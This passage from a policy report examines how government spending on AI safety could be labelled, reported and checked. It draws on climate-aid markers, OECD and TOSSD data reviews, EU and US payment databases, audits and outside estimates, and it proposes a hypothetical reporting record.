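Still, the markers have brought some order. The OECD's handbook suggests scores for typical projects in each sector. On average, donors' mitigation scores matched these suggestions 50% of the time in 2010 and 74% of the time in 2022. Donors also publish scores for each project, not just national totals, which made most of the re-checks possible and gave outsiders far more evidence of the errors.

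### How far the lessons apply to AI safety

AI safety grants, like climate aid, often serve more than one aim, and the official who designed a grant would probably be the first to decide whether it counts as safety spending. If a government published the percentage of mixed projects' budgets that it counts as safety spending, readers could at least recalculate the total using a different percentage.

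Reported spending is also likely to show false growth in the early years. Suppose a research council gives £40 million a year to AI safety, spread evenly across its departments. In the first year, it screens a quarter of its grants and reports £10 million. In the second, it screens them all and reports £40 million. Its safety spending would appear to have quadrupled, although only the amount of screening had changed. Reporting how much spending remains unscreened would prevent this mistake.

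The error rates found in climate aid don't apply directly to AI safety spending. Donors had promised $100 billion a year and faced criticism if they fell short, which gave them a reason to label spending generously as climate aid. Governments have made no comparable joint promise on AI safety, and the one-third target is only a proposal from researchers. Some governments may prefer to label too little of their spending as AI safety. Officials at the American institute, which dropped "safety" from its name, might be reluctant to report its testing of models as safety spending. Applying CARE's 42% to such a government's figure could make it less accurate.

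Recipients of climate aid also have an interest in challenging the numbers. In 2015 India's finance ministry published an estimate of climate finance 26 times smaller than the OECD's. Most AI safety money is spent domestically, and the researchers who receive it have little reason to complain if their ministry exaggerates the amount. But there are probably far fewer AI safety projects to check. A small team was able to re-read 5,200 climate adaptation projects by hand, so another could read every publicly funded AI safety grant in most countries.

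The most useful difference between AI safety spending and climate aid may be timing. The adaptation marker and the $100 billion promise date from the same year, so there is no record of how donors labelled adaptation projects before they had a target to meet. If governments began labelling AI safety grants now and later adopted a spending target, they would have a record from before the target, and a sudden jump in the labelled share would be much easier to question.

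## How reported figures can be checked

The teams that re-read descriptions of climate projects could check whether the labels fitted them, but not whether the descriptions were true or the money had arrived. Checking that requires comparing the government's figures with other evidence, such as the recipient's accounts, payment records, or files that only auditors can access.

### What the OECD's statisticians check

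The OECD's *Creditor Reporting System* (2024) explains that donor governments report their aid to the OECD twice a year, sending preliminary totals in the first quarter and project records in the second half. OECD staff compare each donor's project records with totals it has reported. If a donor reports €500 million of aid but its projects add up to only €460 million, staff can ask about the missing €40 million. This comparison catches slips and omissions, but not projects that the donor has wrongly counted in both sets of figures.

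Staff also read project descriptions. According to the OECD's *DAC Statistical Reporting Issues in 2016* (2017), donors submitted about 250,000 records of their 2015 aid. Staff focused on the largest, which made up 95% of the money, and checked whether each had the right purpose code. Checking one country took between two weeks and five months, depending on the quality of its data and how quickly it answered questions.

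Skipping the smallest projects makes sense for aid as a whole, but it could hide an entire AI safety programme. For example, a research council might spend £950 million on 500 large grants and £50 million on 1,000 small ones. If its AI safety programme consisted of 600 of the small grants, at £50,000 each, all £30 million would be skipped and nobody would read the grant descriptions. The OECD also runs checks by theme, which compare how all donors use a particular label and would be more likely to find the programme.

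The OECD ranked donors on their reporting that year, giving up to 12 points for accuracy, five for punctuality and three for completeness. Britain came last, after submitting a late return that needed many revisions. Japan was one of six donors whose data the OECD called complete and consistent. Yet few of the projects Japan had marked as mainly about climate passed the re-check by Toetzke and colleagues, so even an orderly and punctual return can have doubtful labels.

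Donors can catch many errors before they file their reports. The OECD's *CRS Reporting Checklist* lists tests for the most common inconsistencies and encourages governments to build them into their own systems. A similar checklist for AI safety spending would be easy to make. Its tests could catch a grant whose safety share exceeds 100%, but not an overstated share below that limit.

#### A visit from other governments

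The OECD also organises visits in which statisticians from other countries examine how a donor compiles its figures. In October 2024, officials from the Netherlands and Portugal, an observer from Kazakhstan and four OECD staff spent four days reviewing Czechia's aid statistics. The cost of hosting refugees within Czechia had made up more than 80% of the country's bilateral aid in 2022 and 2023, so its aid total could easily look inflated.

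The OECD's *Peer review on development finance statistics of Czechia* (2025) concluded that the country was cautious in counting refugee costs as aid. Czechia normally counted only the cost of registering new arrivals from Ukraine, which takes a few days at most, and stopped counting once they joined the ordinary welfare system. In 2022 it also counted some emergency help. Refugee costs were a high share of its aid because nearly half a million people had arrived and the aid budget was small.

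This kind of review would suit AI safety well. Most Czech aid has no budget line of its own, so the foreign ministry adds it up afterwards from other ministries' spending, much as a government would have to do for AI safety. The visiting reviewers looked for weak points in that process and recommended longer-serving statistical staff and written guides for each institution. Their advice should improve future figures as well as the ones they examined.

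But a review can only test figures against the agreed rules, and campaigners object to the rules themselves. Eurodad's *The DAC says it's ready to change* cites an estimate that 21% of the aid reported for 2024 was inflated, and criticises donors for counting money they pay themselves for services such as hosting refugees. Czechia could pass the review and campaigners could still regard most of its bilateral aid as inflated. Similarly, a reviewer could confirm that a government had correctly applied a broad definition of AI safety, but someone who prefers a narrow definition would still reject the total.

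### Comparing both sides of a transfer

A donor's reported figures can be checked against the recipient's own records of what arrived. Gualberti, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Total Official Support for Sustainable Development*, comparing TOSSD's 2019 figures with records that Bangladesh, Cameroon and Colombia had collected themselves. As a result, the TOSSD forum planned to introduce a Data Review Mechanism in 2025, starting with figures for 2023.

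The International Forum on TOSSD's *Open Consultation on the TOSSD Recipient Data Review Mechanism* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. A developing country volunteers and looks through an overview of all the support that providers have reported giving it.
2. The forum's secretariat draws a sample of at least 50 projects, covering at least 10% of the money paid to the country that year.
3. The country compares the sample with its own records and points out errors.
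4. The secretariat takes these up with the provider and corrects the data if necessary.

The first step is particularly useful because the country can notice that a large project is missing from a donor's list, which re-reading the list cannot reveal.

The sample may be less informative than its size suggests. In a trial run on paper, the International Forum on TOSSD's *Data review mechanism* (2024) selected 175 Cameroonian projects worth almost $185 million. Two grants from the Global Fund, for HIV and malaria, accounted for $125 million of this. Confirming those two payments would have covered two-thirds of the money but none of the other 173 projects.

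That draft also required the sample to include 5% of a country's projects. The later version raised the minimum share of money from 5% to 10% but no longer mentions a share of projects, so a country with 3,500 projects, as Cameroon had, might now check 50 instead of 175. If 10% of the projects contained errors, a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 1% did, there would be a 60% chance that the sample would miss them all.

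The International Forum on TOSSD called its mechanism a "review" instead of a "validation" to avoid misleading readers about what it can do. If a provider and a recipient cannot agree, the forum can refer the dispute to its steering group. In principle, the mechanism leaves out Pillar II, the part of TOSSD that would cover most AI safety research. This is hard to avoid because countries that benefit from the research may have no record of the spending to check. For example, if a ministry in London pays a university in Bristol to study AI models, Kenya may benefit from the results, but no Kenyan official has a record of the payment.

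Government funding for international organisations can also be checked by comparing two databases. When a government gives one of these organisations money for a specific purpose, it reports the contribution to the OECD's aid database, while TOSSD has collected the figures from the organisation since 2019, according to the OECD. If a donor gave a UN agency $10 million to test AI systems, the two databases would record the same money separately. The figures might differ in any one year, because the agency might spend only $4 million in the first, but a gap that remained at the end of the project would need explaining.

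Domestic spending can also be checked against the recipient's records. A statistician could compare the ministry's list of grants with the ministry income shown in the Bristol university's accounts. For free computing time, they could compare the supercomputing centre's log of hours delivered with the researchers' reports of hours used. Either comparison would test the amount, but it would be much weaker evidence of the purpose, because the researchers probably copied the word "safety" from the call for proposals. If a safety institute spends most of its budget on its own staff, most of its spending has no outside recipient whose records could be compared.

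### Following individual payments

Anyone can check a reported total against public payment records without asking the government or the recipient. How much these records reveal varies greatly with how the money is distributed. Warso and Keseru compared the records the EU keeps for each way of managing its budget. The table applies their findings to a company that tests AI models and receives €10 million of EU-backed money.

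| Route | Who chooses the company | What an outsider can find |
|---|---|---|
| Grant from the European Commission | The Commission or one of its agencies | The company's name and the payment; for research, also a project description and results |
| Regional development money | A national or regional authority | Often a project record, but with patchier coverage after 2020 and no code for AI |
| Loan through a commercial bank, backed by the European Investment Bank | The commercial bank | The name of the bank, but not of the company |
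| Shares bought by a fund that the European Investment Fund supports through InvestEU | The fund's managers | The sum promised to the fund and, on a separate list, the company's name without an amount |
| Pandemic recovery money | The national government | Milestones reached, and the company's name if it is among the country's 100 largest recipients |

Grants that the European Commission manages directly are the easiest to follow. Its Financial Transparency System lists recipients and payments, and a separate database, CORDIS, describes research projects. Software proposes subject tags for each project, and staff review the tags. An analyst could use the tags to find AI projects, read the descriptions to pick out those on safety, and then look up their payments.

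The two databases still have gaps. The Commission has until 30 June to publish the previous year's payments, so a January payment can go unpublished for 17 months. The Financial Transparency System labels some payments "Artificial Intelligence", but that is the name of a budget line in the Digital Europe Programme, so a search for it would miss AI research under other programmes.

When member states share management of EU funds, an outsider has to combine the records of national and regional authorities. Kohesio, the EU's central database of these projects, is comprehensive for 2014 to 2020 but less so for later years. AI projects are mixed in with broadband and other digital spending.

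Amounts invested through funds are almost impossible to trace. Suppose the European Investment Fund promises €30 million to a fund tagged "AI" and "cybersecurity", and the fund buys shares in ten companies, one of which tests AI models. The public lists do not link companies to funds. Even if an analyst worked out the link from news reports, they could not tell whether the testing company received €300,000 or €10 million. The European Innovation Council, which invests in start-ups directly, publishes the size of an investment only if the company agrees.

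#### Searching American contracts

Analysts can look up a US federal contract, its value and the company that won it on USAspending.gov, the central website for federal awards. In testimony to Congress in 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, called the site the official public source of federal spending data but said that problems with the government's data remained.

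Finding all the AI contracts is harder. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counts new contracts whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Its three successive reviews covered periods of very different lengths.

| Period | Contracts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | About 7 |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | About 24 |
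| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | About 58 |

The first two counts are almost the same, but the monthly rate more than tripled from the first to the second. As with research grants, some of the rise may only reflect more frequent use of the term.

Even a contract that the search finds may not show what the AI cost. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials said AI-related costs were hard to understand. If the buyer can't separate the price of an AI tool from the price of the wider system, outsiders can't do so from the contract's entry on a website.

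Payment records would work best for checking AI safety grants and outside contracts. They can show that a university received £2 million on a certain date, which is strong evidence against a claim that the money was never paid or that the amount was £5 million. They are much less useful for salaries and free computing time.

### What national auditors have found

Auditors can demand contracts, invoices and staff records that the public never sees. So far, auditors examining governments' AI records have mostly looked at where agencies use AI, not how much they spend on it.

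American agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of those 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or mistakes, such as leaving out whether a system was already running. Two listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

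If agencies struggle to list their AI systems, they will probably find it harder to list the money spent on them, and harder still to say how much of it was for safety. Asking again may not be enough, because the Department of Homeland Security sent a new inventory in response to the audit and GAO found that it still had gaps.

Britain's National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in 2023, and 37% of the 87 that replied said they had deployed AI. The survey indicated how widely public bodies used AI, but it relied on their own answers. It also counted organisations rather than spending, so a body with one chatbot counted the same as one with dozens of systems.

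Auditors also check every department's accounts each year, but these audits may not verify spending on AI safety. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead a reader of the whole accounts, and often set the threshold at around 1% of spending. For a department that spends £14 billion, that is £140 million, more than twice the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The auditors could approve the accounts without examining the institute's spending, and the accounts would not need to say how much of that spending was for safety.

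A special audit of AI safety spending would be a much stronger check. The European Court of Auditors has shown that an audit office can rebuild an AI total from signed grants. Auditors could also ask an institute for staff timesheets and compare them with its list of projects to see whether, for example, a team listed under "safety" works on trade policy. But such audits are slow, and a government might face one only every five or ten years, so they would be better for testing how it compiles its figures than for confirming each year's total.

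### Estimates from outside government

Researchers sometimes calculate their own total and compare it with the official one. They have done this longest for military spending. Since the early 1980s, the UN has invited governments to report what they spend on their armed forces. Many do not reply, and the UN publishes the replies it receives without auditing them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes separate figures and makes its own estimates where it thinks the official ones are incomplete.

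China is the best-known case. Its official defence budget for 2019 was about 1,213 billion yuan. In a 2021 study, SIPRI's Nan Tian and Fei Su estimated its military spending that year at about 1,660 billion yuan ($240 billion), 37% more than the official budget.

The difference could arise without anyone lying about the defence budget, because Tian and Su added items that China pays for under other headings, such as the paramilitary police, the coast guard, payments to former soldiers, and some military research and construction. They found several of these in other published Chinese budgets and estimated the rest. China's breakdown of its defence budget does not show research spending separately, because it has only three headings (personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment) and equipment includes both research and purchases.

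Independent estimates can also disagree. For 2022, SIPRI put Chinese military spending at about $292 billion, while Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, put it at $711 billion. Much of the gap comes from her adjustment for lower Chinese wages and prices. An outside estimate is therefore no more neutral than an official one unless its author shows each step, as Tian and Su did.

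Researchers may also have to combine figures from different stages of spending. In a comparison of development finance, the Center for Global Development labels China's figures as commitments and draws on AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese projects abroad. When a government publishes little, outsiders may be able to count only the money it has promised.

#### China's public spending on AI research

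Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used AI shares from public grant programmes in its 2019 estimate, which gave a wide range for 2018.

| Type of research | Low estimate | High estimate | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | $1.7 billion | $5.7 billion | 3.4 |
| Military | $0.3 billion | $2.7 billion | 9 |
| Total | $2.0 billion | $8.4 billion | 4.2 |

CSET had low to moderate confidence that the total was a few billion dollars, and more confidence that it was not tens of billions. The estimate was useful for ruling out the most alarming claims about Chinese spending, but it could not show whether China spent more than America. The military range is much wider than the civilian one because much less information on military spending was public.

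In 2021 CSET used purchasing notices to estimate that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. This estimate covers purchases instead of research, so it is not an update of CSET's earlier military figure. Both estimates predate the surge in AI spending that followed ChatGPT, so neither is a guide to what China spends in 2026.

A safety institute's spending would be easier for an outsider to check, because its largest cost is probably staff. If an institute has 200 staff at an average cost of £130,000 each, including offices and pensions, they cost £26 million a year. If it reports spending of £66 million, the other £40 million should appear as grants, contracts or computing. An analyst who could find only £5 million of these would have good reason to ask where the rest went. This calculation would be of little use for a project spread across a hundred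 university departments.

### Secret spending

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies do work that might count as AI safety, such as testing whether an enemy could trick a military AI system. They rarely publish the cost. The EU's Financial Transparency System omits a small number of recipients for security reasons, and the European Investment Bank can withhold information about projects to protect defence or public security.

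US intelligence budgets show how much AI safety spending could be hidden. The government disclosed fiscal year 2024 budgets of $76.5 billion for national intelligence and $29.8 billion for military intelligence, a total of $106.3 billion, but not what the money was for. The next table shows how much AI safety spending that total could include under different assumptions.

| Share of the intelligence budget spent on AI | AI spending | AI safety, if 2% of AI spending | AI safety, if 5% of AI spending |
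|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.1 billion | $21 million | $53 million |
| 5% | $5.3 billion | $106 million | $266 million |

These percentages are only illustrations, but an outsider could not disprove any of them. Even the lowest result is twice the $10 million budget of the American centre that tests AI models. At the high end, secret AI spending would exceed the $3.3 billion that civilian agencies requested for AI research in 2025. A published American total for AI safety could therefore leave out more than it includes, and a ranking of countries could be wrong for the same reason.

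The government can publish total spending while keeping individual projects secret, as it does with the intelligence budget, where it releases only the total. An auditor with security clearance could check a similar total for AI safety and publish an opinion on it. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer have to rely only on the agency that spent the money.

The final table grades each check by how likely it is to expose a seriously wrong figure for AI safety spending, assuming the government cooperates. The grades are my own judgement.

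| Check | Safety institute | Grant programme | Compute subsidy | Defence project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review by statisticians | Fair: tests the method, not each cost | Good, if they read small grants too | Fair: depends on how the government values the hours | Poor: descriptions are vague or missing |
| Comparing both sides | Poor: most money goes to its own staff | Good for amounts, poor for purpose | Good for hours, if both sides keep logs | Poor: recipients can't talk |
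| Public payment records | Fair: shows contracts but not salaries | Good, if the government pays directly | Fair: shows the machine but not its users | Poor |
| Special audit | Good | Good | Good, if auditors can see the users' projects | Fair: needs security clearance |
| Outside estimate | Fair: staff numbers give a rough total | Good, if project descriptions are public | Fair: satellite images and power use show capacity, not purpose | Poor: the range may be too wide to use |

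## Reporting rules that could cover AI safety and compute

Most of these checks would be easier if officials labelled AI spending when they approved it, so that nobody had to search for it years later. In 2024, the European Union's auditors made the closest attempt to require such labels, but their proposal covered AI as a whole, and the European Commission rejected it.

### What the auditors found

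The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) reports that the Commission lacked an accurate overview of the AI projects it was funding. Several departments, agencies and joint bodies managed the money, and nobody had systematically tagged AI projects in the 2014–2020 programmes, so the auditors had to search project titles. The Commission had since begun to tag AI projects in Horizon Europe, but not in its other programmes.

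The EU had also paid for three separate classifications of AI, which were developed without reference to one another. Only nine of the 20 governments that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year targets for public AI spending, and the auditors couldn't tell which national sums would count towards the EU's goal of €20 billion a year.

The auditors recommended that the Commission design, by the end of 2025, a framework for tagging AI support across all EU spending. It would apply the same criteria everywhere, both when officials planned spending and when they spent the money. Readers could then have compared plans with results, which is very hard with the Commission's present figures. The auditors also asked for AI-specific targets and indicators, but not for a safety label. A common AI tag would still have produced a list of projects from which someone could pick out the ones on safety.

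### Why the Commission refused

The European Commission rejected both requests. It replied that the EU's institutions had already agreed which priorities to track across the 2021–2027 budget, namely climate, biodiversity and gender equality. It said that tracking another would take a lot of work and require data that the programmes' laws did not oblige anyone to supply. It would also mean more paperwork for recipients and national governments, which the Commission was trying to reduce. The Commission rejected indicators because it thought AI was changing too fast for them to stay relevant.

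The legal argument was the strongest of these, because the Commission could not easily demand new data from national authorities halfway through a seven-year budget. It could, however, have designed a framework for the next budget.

The argument about cost was weaker. The Commission was already tagging Horizon Europe, and it said in the same reply that support for AI research came mainly from Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme. Digital Europe has a separate objective for AI, so tagging it would probably have taken little extra work. Cost is a much better reason for leaving out regional funds and bank loans, because other organisations choose the recipients and hold the records.

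The argument about fast-changing technology is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's agreement, in the same reply, to set a new target for AI investment. Measuring progress towards a target requires a stable definition of AI, as an indicator does.

In November 2024 the EU's finance ministers gave their view in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024). Warso and Keseru describe this as an endorsement of the Commission's position, which is accurate on tagging but only partly so on indicators. On tagging, the ministers cited the same agreed list of priorities and preferred to put effort into commercialising research "rather than increasing the monitoring burden on beneficiaries". On indicators, they agreed with the auditors that measurable ones were necessary, and asked the Commission to assess whether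 AI needed its own and to look for ways to improve monitoring in the next budget.

### What has happened since

By June 2026 the EU still had no common AI tag. Warso and Keseru found that EU databases each label AI differently or not at all. The European Innovation Council's database puts AI in a category with data and information technology, while the European Investment Bank's list of projects has no AI category. Anyone who wants a total for AI has to combine these sources by hand, and will probably miss some projects and overcount others.

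The European Commission has instead focused on estimates. In its Apply AI strategy, it announced an AI Observatory to develop indicators and follow trends. According to the law firm Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025), the Commission planned to set up the Observatory in the second quarter of 2026 and use its findings to propose a target for public and private AI investment. The Western Balkans Info Hub's *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance* adds that the Observatory would start by tracking investment with a method developed with the OECD. In May 2026, the European Commission (2026) announced reports on AI policy that it had written with the OECD.

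This is probably the method behind the €257 billion estimate. If so, the Observatory's totals will not show safety spending, and a government could move closer to the new target without funding any more AI.

The EU's next long-term budget is a better opportunity for tagging. The European Parliament's *Budget expenditure tracking and performance framework* (2025) summarises a proposed law that would create a single system for monitoring spending and results after 2027. DG MARE's *Expenditure tracking and performance framework* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's maritime department, shows that the system would track money by type of activity. If the law included an activity type for AI safety, it could provide the legal basis that the Commission lacked in 2024. Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position in June 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Budget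 expenditure tracking and performance framework*, so lawmakers still had time to ask for this addition.

Even with an activity type, it would still be unclear how much of a mixed project to count. The environmental network CAN Europe and its partners examined more than 100 of the proposed types and found "grave shortcomings", particularly in how the draft tracks climate and environmental spending.

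### A record built from existing rules

No organisation appears to have published a reporting standard for AI safety spending. The closest proposal comes from Warso and Keseru, who call for a standard AI tag across the EU's funding instruments, fewer exemptions from the requirement to name final recipients, and public ledgers for major public-private schemes. Their proposal is about AI in general and does not cover the share of spending that goes to safety or computing hours.

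The next table shows a hypothetical reporting record that covers AI safety and compute. No government uses this record, but nearly every field in it resembles a rule or practice that already exists somewhere.

| Field | What the government enters | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The public body that bears the cost | TOSSD |
| Recipient | The organisation that finally uses the money | The EU's payment database |
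| Instrument | Grant, contract, own spending, loan, guarantee, shares, tax relief or computing time | Aid statistics, for most of these |
| Stage | Announced, committed or paid | Aid statistics |
| Period | The dates the sum covers | Government accounts |
| Safety definition | Narrow, middle or broad, with a version number | None for safety; NITRD defines AI for American agencies |
| Share for safety | A percentage and the reason for it | Britain's climate reporting, which counts parts of projects |
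| Computing time | Hours, type of chip, and value at cost | Yearly data on the use of the EU's Gigafactories |
| Supporting document | A grant agreement, audited account or usage log | TOSSD's rules on private finance |
| Grade of evidence | One letter for the amount and one for the purpose | The confidence levels in CSET's estimates for China |

An A would mean that someone independent had checked the entry against the underlying files. A B would mean that outsiders could check it from public documents, and a C would mean that the government's own statement was the only evidence they had. The amount and the purpose need separate grades because payment records are much better evidence of how much was spent than of what it was spent on.

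Two grants suggest that the hardest field to fill in would be the share of a project's work that counts as safety. The auditors list the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network that received €7.4 million from Horizon Europe for 2022 to 2025. Its payer, instrument, amount and period are already public, and judging by its title, most of its work would probably meet the middle definition. Another network, ENFIELD, received €11.3 million for "Trustworthy and Green AI". If officials decided that half of its work was about safety, it would add about €5.7 million to the total. If they decided that trustworthiness was a minor part of a project on energy use, it might add nothing. No one is currently required to choose a percentage or justify it.

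### The record in use

Suppose a country supports AI in four ways. Its safety institute spends €20 million in a year. A research programme pays out its full €50 million that year, including €12 million for safety projects. The government has just bought the €200 million cluster from the earlier example, and safety researchers' share of it costs €3.3 million a year. The government has also guaranteed a €100 million loan for a commercial data centre, and the lender has not claimed on the guarantee.

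A minister who labelled all of this as AI safety could announce €370 million. The record gives €35.3 million.

| Item | Headline sum | Safety spending this year | Listed separately | Grade (amount, purpose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | €200 million over ten years, or €20 million this year | €20.0 million | None | A, B |
| Research programme | €50 million | €12.0 million | €38 million for other AI research | B, B |
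| Cluster | €200 million | €3.3 million | 1.7 million hours, worth €5.0 million at rental prices | C, C |
| Guarantee | €100 million | 0 | €100 million at risk | B, not applicable |
| **Total** | **€370 million** | **€35.3 million** | **Not added up** | |

The institute's €20 million covers one year of a ten-year commitment. If the announcement had included the full €200 million, its total would have been €550 million.

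Most of the fall from €370 million to €35.3 million comes from the cluster. This year's figure excludes €196.7 million of its price because safety researchers use a small part of it and it will last five years. The guarantee accounts for another €100 million of the fall, and the rest of the research programme for €38 million.

The separate lines are more useful than the total. A reader who wants to know how much cash went to safety can add the first two lines to get €32 million. Someone comparing access to computing power can use the 1.7 million hours. The €100 million at risk matters to taxpayers, although none of it has paid for safety work. If the lender later claimed €30 million, the government would report a payment that year with a safety share of zero, because the loan was for an ordinary data centre.

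Readers could also replace choices they disagreed with. Say the programme's €12 million consists of €8 million for projects solely on safety and half of an €8 million project on alignment training. Counting none of the alignment project would reduce the country's total to €31.3 million, and counting all of it would raise the total to €39.3 million. Valuing the computing time at rental prices, with everything else unchanged, would give €37.0 million.

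The payer and recipient fields help prevent double counting. If the institute had used some of its budget to buy time on the same cluster, the cluster's operator would appear as a recipient, and a statistician would know to subtract the payment once.

### Objections to a standard

The Commission's worry about administrative cost is reasonable, but reporting on AI safety could take little work. In a country that funds 10,000 AI projects a year, an official who spent five minutes on each to decide whether it might concern safety would need about 830 hours. If 300 projects passed this screening and each full record took an hour, the total would be about 1,130 hours, less than one full-time post. Most of the fields would come from files that officials already hold, so recipients would have few new questions to answer.

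The cost would be much higher in a country that had no list of its AI projects. Such a country could begin with its safety institute, research councils and largest computing centres, and report how much other spending it had not screened. More paperwork would not necessarily help. The auditors describe an EU-funded project on cybersecurity for driverless cars that led to no commercial product, even though its plan for using its results grew from about eight pages to 117.

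Gaming is harder to prevent. The EU's pilot scheme for AI and blockchain companies shows what can happen when funding depends on a loosely defined label. Private fund managers chose the companies, and their applications did not have to describe the companies' AI work. The auditors looked up 20 of the 155 companies, chosen at random, and found substantial evidence of AI or blockchain innovation at only six. Twelve had little or none, and two no longer existed. Because the sample is small, the true share of innovators could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, but even 54% is poor for a scheme meant to fund innovators. A company's website may also not describe all its work.

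A safety target would give ministries a similar reason to count too much spending as safety. The record would make some of this visible, though it could not prevent it. If a ministry raised one €10 million project's safety share from zero to 100%, the invented country's total would rise by €10 million to €45.3 million without any new money. Anyone could find the cause if the government kept the old entry beside the new one. Many public lists don't allow this comparison. The European Investment Fund publishes its lists of recipients as PDF files with no record of changes, so readers can only see what changed if they saved the earlier version. The EU could also settle its tags before the Commission proposes its new investment goal, to have a record from before the target.

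Governments will also object that some safety work has to stay secret. The rules could let them withhold a project's name and description but still require them to report the sum. If €3 million of the institute's €20 million paid for classified tests, readers would see €17 million in detail and €3 million marked as withheld, with a C for purpose. If the exact sum would identify a single contractor, the government could report a range instead. This exemption would need to be narrow, because existing ones go well beyond national security. The European Investment Bank, for example, may refuse access to information that would harm a company's commercial interests.

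The Commission's point that AI changes quickly also applies to AI safety. Warso and Keseru note that funders used to label projects with specific terms, such as "computer vision", but since the early 2020s have increasingly used a general "AI" tag instead, which makes long-term trends harder to follow. Even in the same month, one commercial database, Crunchbase, listed 8,036 AI companies founded in Europe since 2020, while another, Dealroom, listed 13,361. The counts differ partly because the databases cover different companies and partly because they define AI differently.

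Statisticians could publish one year's figure under both the old and the new definition, as with a change in an institute's mandate. This adds work in the year of the change, but far less than relabelling every old project would.

The last objection, that spending is a poor measure of results, is largely correct. An institute that spends €3 million on a test another could run for €1 million will look more generous without making anyone safer. The auditors found that AI grants from Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme, led to fewer patent applications per €10 million than the programme as a whole. Patents would be an even worse measure for safety research, which is most useful when others can freely copy it.

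Judging value for money still requires spending figures as well as results. The record could link each grant to its published results without scoring them. The Commission has already agreed to send recipients of Horizon Europe grants a questionnaire one to four years after their projects end. The questionnaire will cover commercial use of the results, and the Commission could easily add a question about whether developers or regulators have adopted a safety method.

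### Who could run it

The record would need a host to maintain the definitions, collect the entries and question doubtful ones. The table compares four candidates, and the ratings are judgements.

| Host | Membership | Access to data | Independence | Position of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Good: it already collects research and aid data from governments | Fair: its members fund and oversee it | Not a member, though the OECD publishes some official Chinese research statistics |
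| TOSSD forum | Rich and developing countries, and international organisations | Good for support abroad, patchy for research at home | Fair: its members set the rules | Does not appear to report |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Good for the institutes' own budgets, poor for other ministries | Poor: institutes would report on themselves | Not a member |
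| Independent research body | None needed | Limited to public documents and voluntary replies | Good, if no government dominates its funding | Researchers could estimate its spending from public sources |

The OECD is the most practical choice to collect the figures because it wrote many of the rules the record uses. But if OECD staff question a government's figures, the government can usually leave them unchanged.

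The TOSSD forum has a wider reach. Adding an AI safety label to its existing form might be the quickest way to start, although the figures would probably leave out confidential testing. The institutes understand the subject best and could write the definitions, but they should not assess their own spending.

Each choice would leave out different countries. Kenya and Singapore belong to the network of institutes but not to the OECD, and India and Brazil are also outside the OECD. China's absence would matter most because it is one of the largest AI powers. China is already a member of the United Nations and might be more willing to report to a UN body. But many UN requests for military spending figures go unanswered.

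Dividing the work would avoid the worst of these problems. The institutes could propose definitions, the OECD could collect the records, and an independent group could re-read a sample of them and estimate spending for countries that did not report. The group's estimate for China should appear on a separate line, with a range, because a figure estimated from public budgets is not equivalent to one a ministry compiled from its own files.

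Any host would also need steady funding. The Commission launched AI Watch in 2018 to monitor AI across the EU, but its research centre had a mandate to supply data only for 2019 to 2021. At the time of the audit, the Commission had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023. It then began collecting data again with the OECD, whose estimates differ too much from AI Watch's to combine into one series.
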